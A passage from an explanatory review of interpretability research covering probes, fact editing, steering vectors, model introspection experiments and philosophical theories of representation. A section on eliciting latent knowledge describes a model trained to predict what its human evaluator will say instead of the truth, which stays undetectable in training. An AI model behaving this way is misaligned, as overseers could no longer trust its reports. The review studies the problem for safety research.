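| Probability of producing the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 | 3/8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check it | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.245 | about 0 | 5/8 |
| Linear probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 8/8 |

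The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe had the highest K for all three models and all four question types. Its relative advantage over the best output-based score averaged 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. Under a stricter test, the figure was 7.2 per cent.

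Using a probe to choose among a model's sampled answers is more demanding than using it to classify single statements, because the probe has to compare answers to the same question. In one study, choosing answers this way raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. An earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), reported gains as large as 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, mainly those where the model's sampled answers didn't favour the correct one.

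*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most such knowledge isn't hidden. It compares the scores that models gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word when judging whether an answer was valid. The difference between the two scores ranked valid answers above invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe raised this accuracy by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The models' final answers were poor mainly because the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place, and adjusting one number fixed this.

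That explanation doesn't fully account for the earlier result, since *Inside-Out* had already compared its probe with the probability of "True", which can rank answers without a cut-off. A second finding is more damaging, because it shows that in the usual setting, where models generate their own answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the answers matched or beat the probes on new data. Some probes may therefore have learned what correct answers tend to look like.

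*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) avoids trained probes by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model produce the rest. It compares the results with those from first tokens of wrong answers that are equally likely and of the same type, to check that the hint alone doesn't account for the results. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of the definition in *Inside-Out*, which can count a model as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without checking that it has related information, such as that Paris is in France.

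### Editing the Othello board

To test whether the Othello network uses the board it encodes, Li and colleagues changed its activations until their probe decoded a different board, for example with one piece's colour reversed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

They got similar results for boards that no legal game can produce. This is strong evidence at level 5, because the network couldn't have memorised the legal moves for such a board from its training games. Nanda and colleagues later made successful edits by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction.

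These edits count as evidence because changing one piece has many consequences under the rules of Othello, and the model's predictions matched them. An edit that changed only one predicted move would have been much less informative.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a fact in the weights of a language model. To find where the fact seemed to matter, they added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model lost the right answer, then restored its original activations one place at a time. Restoring the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, helped most to recover the answer. They then changed the weights of one such block to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to differently worded prompts.

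A simplified version of the edit shows what it can prove. Let a be the list of neuron activations for "Eiffel Tower", B the weights that turn this list into the block's output, and r the output that would lead later layers to "Rome". The new weights are

B′ = B + (r − Ba)aᵀ/‖a‖².

Multiplying by a gives B′a = Ba + (r − Ba) = r, as intended. For any other list of activations c, the output changes by (r − Ba) × (a·c)/‖a‖², which is zero if c is at right angles to a. The edit can therefore be precise even when many facts share the same weights. (The actual method also corrects for correlations between the neurons' activations.)

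This calculation doesn't require B to have contained the tower's location beforehand. The same formula would write "Rome" into a block unrelated to Paris, as long as later layers respond to r. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the size of a layer's effect on the answer in the restoration test was of almost no use in predicting how well an edit there would work, and that the layers with the largest effect weren't reliably the best ones to edit.

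Edited facts are also less complete than the Othello boards. In a 2024 study that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes, Niu and colleagues found that edits often failed to carry over to synonyms and to the inverse relation. A model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" but leave the tower out of a list of sights in Rome. Such an edit shows that a change in one place can control an answer, but not that the fact was stored there or that the model now has the new fact in any general form.

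### One steering vector, four behaviours

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations instead of changing its weights. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues against calling a vector the model's direction for negativity just because adding it reliably makes the model's answers negative in tone. The paper's two experiments test ideas that usually accompany the linear representation hypothesis: that adding more of a direction makes the same feature stronger, and that adding two directions combines their features.

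In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. In the second, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one.

Later layers are nonlinear, so a few neurons are enough to make such results possible. If s is the strength of the added vector, the expression

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

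is 1 at s = 2 and zero whenever s is below 1 or above 3. A behaviour that depends on it appears only in the middle of that range, and similar expressions could produce other behaviours at other strengths. Two vectors can likewise trigger a behaviour only in combination, through a neuron like the one that computes "and" in the theory section. What Hewitt adds is evidence that common language models respond in this way to vectors for ordinary steering tasks.

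One can object that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt searched for ones with exactly these properties. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders, or from averaging activations, are no more natural, and challenges critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Measuring whether ordinary text moves activations along these vectors about as far as the experiments do could settle part of the question. If it never does, the experiments mainly describe how a model reacts to states it would never otherwise be in. If it does, the experiments are a serious problem for any account that gives each direction one meaning.

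Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) also found evidence that consistent directions matter, since steering works better when the activation differences used to build the vector point in similar directions. But successful steering is a poor way to identify a feature. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder latents and found the matching latent among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. The problems with autoencoders described earlier may partly explain this result, but the two methods clearly don't find the same directions.

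### Why rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honesty

Instead of reading activations, which is difficult, developers could train a model to report what it has worked out, even about things they can't check. Christiano and colleagues (2021) called the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

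They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. In one example, a model has to say whether a piece of code is correct:

- Y is whether the code really is correct.
- D is the model's answer, which it bases on what it can observe.
- E is the judgement of a human engineer, who sees the code but not Y itself.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D agrees with E and 0 otherwise.

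The model also has a subjective version of the diagram, which represents its beliefs. An answer is truthful if it equals Y, and honest if it is the most probable value of Y given the subjective diagram and the observations. A badly informed model can therefore be honest but wrong. Friedl and colleagues show that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, which makes rewarding true answers look promising.

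Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in training. One model answers with its best guess about Y, and another answers with its best guess about what the engineer will say. Friedl and colleagues call the second an evaluation simulator. Both give the same answers and get the same reward on every training example. They differ only later, when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. According to the theorem, a training method that is indifferent between models that perform optimally during training may produce the simulator instead of an honest model if the engineer would make a mistake in some situation outside training.

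A companion theorem covers engineers who make predictable mistakes during training, such as always missing a certain kind of bug. A model then earns more reward by repeating the mistake, so every model that performs optimally is a simulator. The theorem also assumes, among other technical conditions, that the model's answer affects only its reward.

The first theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Given that assumption, the proof is short. Two goals fit the training data equally well, so the method may produce a model with either. But real training methods favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, and if they strongly favoured honest models, a simulator might be very unlikely. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what developers can rule out, so their result concerns the lack of a guarantee and doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong.

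They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions make the problem easier, because a model whose internal variables don't match human concepts might have no honest answer to give.

The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide more feedback. A probe could in principle distinguish the honest model from the simulator, because the two may differ internally while giving the same answers. But training a probe on the engineer's labels leaves the same ambiguity as training the model on them, because "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" have the same label in every training example.

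## Evidence from what models report about their own states

If rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honest reports, researchers have to check a model's reports against what happens inside it. How they check depends on what the report is about. "Kenya is in Africa" is a claim about the world. "I'm 90 per cent sure" expresses confidence, which researchers can test by counting how often such answers are right. "My activations contain something about bread" describes an internal state, so testing it requires knowing what that state was. Only a report of this last kind could show that a network has literal access to its own features.

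### Confidence in an answer

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities that larger language models assigned to answers were reasonably well calibrated when the options appeared in a suitable format. Models could also learn to predict whether they knew an answer, according to the summary in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

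A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being informative. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether its answer is right or wrong. Confidence can also be informative but badly calibrated, as with the misplaced cut-off between "yes" and "no" in the previous section. It can also be incoherent. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite their own 2025 finding that the degrees of belief models report don't satisfy basic axioms of probability.

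A model's confidence may come from the question alone, even when it is both calibrated and informative. Obscure questions are hard for most models, and a model could learn this in training without any access to its current state.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some features track whether a model has information about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one sparse autoencoder latent that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The second responds to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to a non-existent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

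The researchers then changed these latents while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the "unknown" latent made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that latent's direction from the weights that write to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. Raising the "known" latent reduced them only slightly, though in one published example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Raising the "unknown" latent also weakened attention to the name in later parts of the model, some of which normally retrieve facts about it, which partly explains the refusals.

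This is good evidence that the model uses the features (level 5), although the changes were large, about twice the usual length of the activation vector. The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted the answer only a little. Lindsey also mentions an earlier case study in which the mechanism for recognising a name seemed to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. The model could therefore recognise a name without having any relevant fact to retrieve.

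### How a correct report can come about

A model's report about an internal state can be correct without depending on that state, because the model may have learned the phrase. For example, a model can truthfully describe itself as a transformer because it learned to in training, without inspecting itself.

A model may also infer its state from the text. In a 2025 study, Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's own activations and showed the model some examples. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences, so it seemed to have access to its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers could predict such labels just as well from the words alone. When they used labels that didn't follow the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more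 common label.

To rule out both explanations, researchers have to change the state, keep the text the same, and see whether the report changes. Lindsey adds two requirements. The state must not influence the report through anything the model has already written, since the model could infer the state by reading its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own, instead of merely putting it into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

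### Concept injection

Lindsey's method, concept injection, adds a direction representing a concept to a model's activations. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials Lindsey added the bread direction while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, and on control trials left the activations unchanged.

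The result depends on both the hit rate, which is how often the model reports an injection when there was one, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports one when there wasn't. A model that always reports an injection scores 100 per cent on both. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, and it gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, so the difference is real.

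When researchers inject a concept into a model, the model's detecting the injection is better evidence that it knows its own states than its naming the concept. Adding a direction for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it knows its own states, but that direction has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and, without mentioning injections, asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the matching direction to the activations before the word, the model called it an accident less often and instead made up a reason for having said it. Adding the direction after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the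 text.

### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma 3 27B. They also tested a version of Gemma without the "refusal direction" that makes it decline requests.

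| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each rate | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The Gemma figures are for a fairly weak injection. At twice the strength, the unmodified model reported about 39 per cent of injections.

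All the models reported far more injections than they could name correctly. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8 per cent were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the direction before the answer began, Qwen reported injections about as often, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. On this account, correct names come mostly from the direction pushing the output towards the word.

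The ability to detect injections seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there had been one.

### Saying yes more often

An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but Lederman and Mahowald used controls closer to the original prompt. At one setting, Qwen under injection claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as injections into itself. It reported its own more often only at some layers, where the effect remained under all the controls. For small models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026)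 attributes the whole effect to a general shift towards yes.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could locate an injected concept. They marked ten tokens in the prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model's first token had to name the position or answer "none", so an injection that only pushed the model towards saying yes couldn't produce the right answer. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position on 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They correctly answered "none" on 63 to 89 per cent of clean trials. Injecting random directions of the same size gave below-chance results, so the size of the change alone wasn't enough. The test used only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so the rates for arbitrary concepts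 are probably lower.

The mechanism studies also count against the idea that an injection simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma's later layers that favour "no" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, which together suppress these "no" features. When the researchers reset the "no" features to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Resetting the 200 features that most favour "yes" made no meaningful difference.

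Zou and colleagues found two small groups of attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens). One group influences whether the model names any position, and the other influences which position it names. When the two groups received signals from injections at different positions, the model usually named the position whose signal went to the second group. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much for the yes-or-no question, so answering that question and naming a position may use different mechanisms.

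### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

These experiments establish a causal link from the changed activations to the report, but they leave open what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, "my activations were changed" and "my current state is unusual" are always true or false together. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and nobody edits its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Both models still failed to distinguish prompting from injection when the answer choices included manipulation through the prompt.

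*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar confusion in models that process images. In 49 per cent of trials with one prompt, the models listed the injected concept among the things they had seen.

Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is not introspection in the strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector gets too long would be accurate, but it wouldn't represent its own state as such. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective if the report depends on the internal state, by an internal route, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Much of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Both sides can accept that some models respond to unusual activations, but the evidence that models can access the *content* of those activations is much weaker.

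### Information that doesn't reach the report

Other studies found that models' reports did not track their internal states. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is chance level. Linear probes on two of the models detected the change with 75.0 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a change and separated the runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

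*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports much the same result for an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained readable where the answer forms, but the model reported it no more often than matched controls would predict, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points.

Ferrara's result is hard to compare with that of Zou and colleagues, who also used fairly small models but chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best. The prompt also affects detection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept only into an earlier part of the conversation. Macar and colleagues report that adding accurate information about how introspection could work raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent.

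Training can improve detection further. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. After fine-tuning, one of Ferrara's models correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs. Such gains may mean that the ability was present but suppressed, or that training created it. They can also be misleading. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, adding a direction that encourages reports produced correct reports on 38.7 per cent of trials with one prompt, but raised false alarms to 83 per cent with another.

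### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Freedman and Toni tested models' explanations of ordinary choices, without injecting anything into the models. They asked models from four families to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from the same model's other choices, then multiplied it by the difference between the two options on that attribute. If efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9, an option one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety gains 1.2 from efficacy and 1.8 from safety, so safety is the inferred reason.

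The weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0 per cent of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes contributed about equally (42.0 per cent) than when one clearly dominated (11.0 per cent).

Removing attributes from the prompt helps to show whether the inferred or the stated one better explains a model's choice. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36.0 per cent. The stated reasons were therefore often incomplete or wrong. Where they were right, the model could have relied on common sense, since it can say that efficacy matters in a drug without using any information about how it made the choice.

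Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, removed that possibility by making the preferences random. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with arbitrary weights for attributes such as a washing machine's noise and price. They never stated these weights in training. In a separate conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier choices, they asked it to report the weights.

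| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reported weights with those behind the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to make good choices before it could report how it made them, and its ability to report developed without any training on reports.

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the choices and the reports had a common cause by training 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character. One model in each pair was built on the early stage and the other on the late stage. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, while choosing relied most on layer 49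 in the inaccurate ones.

Every model that reported accurately was built on the late stage, so some of the difference could come from the extra training. A separate experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 layers, the model chose well but couldn't report its weights accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate, which suggests that a preference has to be stored early enough for later layers to report it.

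## Philosophical argument: when an internal state represents something

Researchers can read features from a model's activations, alter them and compare them with what the model reports. Whether an activation also *represents* something, such as a text being in French, depends on the standard for representation, which differs between machine learning and philosophy.

### A loose sense and a strict one

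In machine learning, almost any activation vector counts as a representation of the input that produced it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this usage for engineering because it lets people describe and compare internal states without first settling a philosophical dispute. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, place it at the least demanding of three levels, where a state represents whatever it carries information about. The middle level requires that the system could use the information for its goals, and the strictest requires that it actually does.

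Under the least demanding standard, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues think this is good enough for some projects, such as measuring disentanglement, but it gives no single answer to what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about a line in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture, so it represents all three. The standard also can't explain how a state could represent something incorrectly. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, although their visual system carries as much information about the scene as before.

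Philosophers of cognitive science want a stricter notion because they use representations to explain behaviour. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often outside the system, and that scientists postulate to explain how it performs a task.

### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. On a street map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be one neuron's activation, or the activation vector's component along some direction, and the content might be "is written in French".

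Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that both senses appear in the same papers. In their 2020 work on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which makes features parts of the network, but they also mention "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean properties of the input but sometimes call features directions.

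Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the two senses of "feature" belong to different research questions. One is what a network represents (the content), and the other is which parts of it do the representing (the vehicles). Confusing them makes a weak result sound strong, because "the model has a French feature" may mean only that some direction tends to be active on French text. A sparse autoencoder's latents are candidate vehicles, and the label on a latent is a hypothesis about its content.

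A network may have several kinds of vehicle of representation. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, counts both directions spread over many neurons and distances between activation vectors. The distances count because attention heads compute with them. If no operation used them, they would represent nothing. Mallory also distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of its activations.

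### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a layer's activations represent a property while a model performs a task, and gives a test for each.

**Information.** The activations must carry information about the property. With Z for the property and h for the activations, the amount is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

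where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. If half of the texts are French, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe whose average loss on new texts is 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

The model must **use** that information for the task. The test is an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property but leaves the readings of probes for other properties almost unchanged. The model's output should then get worse in the way expected from losing that information. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both towards 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably changed something else.

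**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the state to be wrong. A layer that carries no information about French doesn't represent French at all, so it can't misrepresent it. Misrepresentation occurs when a layer generally carries the information, but later layers treat one particular vector as a sign of something false. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one would alter the vector until the probes classify the word as a noun, keep their other outputs fixed, and check whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

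The third criterion comes from an old difficulty called the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren trace to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state represents whatever causes it, then a "dog" state that is also triggered by a horse in bad light represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and the person made no mistake in taking the horse for a dog. So correlation alone, however reliable, can't determine what a state represents.

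Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends a different list. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

1. R carries information about z.
2. S can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

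Yetman claims that the conditions are sufficient together and leaves open whether each is necessary. The last two do much to narrow down what a state represents. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. A driver's use of the map has nothing to do with the ink, so for the driver the map represents only the streets.

The possibility of error is deliberately left off this list. Harding follows Shea (2018), who holds in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman replies that accuracy and success don't always go together. A map that is right only about the highways works perfectly for a highway driver, and an accurate map held the wrong way round reliably leads to failure.

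This is a good objection to equating error with failure, but it doesn't show that something could represent without being able to be wrong. The highway driver's map is still wrong about the side streets. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a sensible compromise, in which any theory of content should account for the possibility of error, but something else determines the content.

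### What a history of training adds

Yetman doesn't say what determines the content of states in language models. According to one family of theories, teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its history. In Ruth Millikan's classic version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because evolution favoured creatures that used it that way. Responding to a horse in bad light is then an error, because responding to horses isn't the state's function.

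Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard objection to theories that make content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but on these theories its states would have no content because it has no history. Shea accepts that the copy's states would lack content at first, but adds that they would acquire it as the copy learned from its surroundings. Shea's account relies on task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised. States get their content from the information that explains how the system achieves these outcomes.

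This version can apply to neural networks, which have no evolutionary past but a long record of feedback, though the details are unsettled. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether picking up a task from examples in a prompt should also count. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that teleosemantics explains what states mean in a system that already uses contents, but not how a system comes to use them. The theory therefore doesn't explain when a network that starts from random weights begins to use contents.

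Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, argue on empirical grounds that researchers should study how features form. They trained sparse autoencoders at seven points in the training of two small language models and matched latents across those points by the tokens that activated them. About 50 latents in each model persisted through most of training. Removing all of them from the finished larger model raised its loss by 0.52, while removing the same number of similarly general latents that hadn't persisted raised it by 0.14. In the smaller model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error.

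Early in training, the persistent latents already responded to much the same tokens as at the end, although their directions were still far from final. The apparent content therefore stayed much the same while the direction, its candidate vehicle, changed. However, matching latents by the tokens they respond to guarantees some of that stability.

The study measures how much a feature matters to the finished model, not what the feature represents. Removing the same latents from an exact copy of the network would reduce performance just as much, even if the copy's weights had been assembled by chance. So history is useful evidence about a network's present organisation, but Shea makes the stronger claim that two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states represent, which no experiment on the finished weights can test.

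### French in a crowded layer

The example layer from the first section has two dimensions and three features, with French along (0.71, 0.71), dogs along (−0.71, 0.71) and dates along (1, 0). Suppose later layers use the French direction to choose French words.

Harding would treat the layer's whole pattern of activations as one vehicle with several contents, whereas Mallory allows each direction to be a vehicle. The difference is partly in how they describe the same network. The factual question is whether the network's information about French can change while its information about dates stays the same.

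Overlap alone doesn't prevent that. If the layer held only French and dates, a linear decoder could read French along (0, 1.41) and dates along (1, −1). Adding one unit of French would then raise the French reading by 1 and leave the date reading unchanged, although the two feature directions are only 45 degrees apart.

When a feature for dogs is added to the layer, no three linear readings can vary independently, because fixing two of them fixes the whole vector. Harding similarly points out that a common method of erasing a property from activations must disturb other properties when there are more properties than dimensions.

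A nonlinear decoder can sometimes avoid this problem. If a passage is in French and mentions a date, with both features at strength 1, the vector is (1.71, 0.71). Deleting the French feature leaves (1, 0). A decoder that reads dates along their own direction gives 1.71 before the deletion and 1 after it, while sparse optimisation, described in the theory section, finds a date of strength 1 both times. Overlapping directions can therefore be separate vehicles, but whether they are depends on how later layers read them and can't be determined from the angles alone.

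The same goes for interference, such as the false French reading of 0.71 from an English passage that mentions a date. If the content were whatever raises that reading, it would be "in French, or mentions a date", which is Fodor's problem again. On Shea's account the content can still be French, provided that training kept this use of the direction because it helped to predict French text. The date then causes a false reading, whose importance varies:

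- If later layers ignore French readings below 0.8, the interference doesn't reach the output and is just noise.
- If later layers respond by making French words more likely, correcting the reading should improve the prediction. By Harding's test, the state misrepresents the passage.
- If later layers decode the vector properly, the false reading exists only in the researcher's probe.

Superposition makes some errors unavoidable. An English passage about dogs (strength 1) that is full of dates (strength 1.41) produces (0.71, 0.71), the same vector as a French text, so no later layer can distinguish the two. If French texts were far more common in training, treating this vector as French was the best policy, and the network misrepresents the English passage. The strict notion of representation requires that a state can be wrong about French, so this mistake is no reason to deny that the layer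 represents French.

Overlap between features can also provide evidence, as it did for "Beatles" in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. When a band member's surname causes an error in such a network, the error is more like a reasonable guess that turns out wrong than like noise.

Even if a single neuron were dedicated to French, what it represents would remain somewhat uncertain. In ordinary training text, being written in French goes together with containing many words like *le* and *est*. An English article about French grammar could contain many of these words without being written in French. If no training text had one property without the other, and later layers respond to both in the same way, it is hard to see what could make one the content and not the other.

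### When several dictionaries fit

Different sparse autoencoders can learn dictionaries that describe the same activations equally well. This doesn't by itself make it indeterminate what the activations represent, because that also depends on how the network uses them, and a dictionary only has to fit the activations. If a later neuron responds to French whatever the topic, a dictionary with separate latents for French and dogs describes the network's use of the layer better than one that combines them in a single latent.

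Sometimes even interventions can't show which property a network's activations represent. Harding accepts that if nobody can change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to control it or to understand how it generalises.

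The comparison works well for dictionaries that differ in detail, since a latent for dogs and several latents for breeds can all be accurate. It doesn't help with dictionaries that predict different results for the same intervention, because at most one of those predictions can be right. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found are a milder case. The subspace they share across runs could have a definite content even if no single axis does, just as a place on a map is definite however one draws the grid.

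### Is it only a convenient summary?

A sceptic can accept these distinctions and still say that "the layer represents French" is shorthand for many multiplications. A stronger view, which Harding calls an error theory, is that the shorthand is misleading. On that view, one can describe a network's arithmetic or its inputs and outputs, but representations explain nothing at any level in between. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* raises a related worry. Researchers tend to define features as the basic units of the algorithm a network implements, but there may be no unique, clean algorithm.

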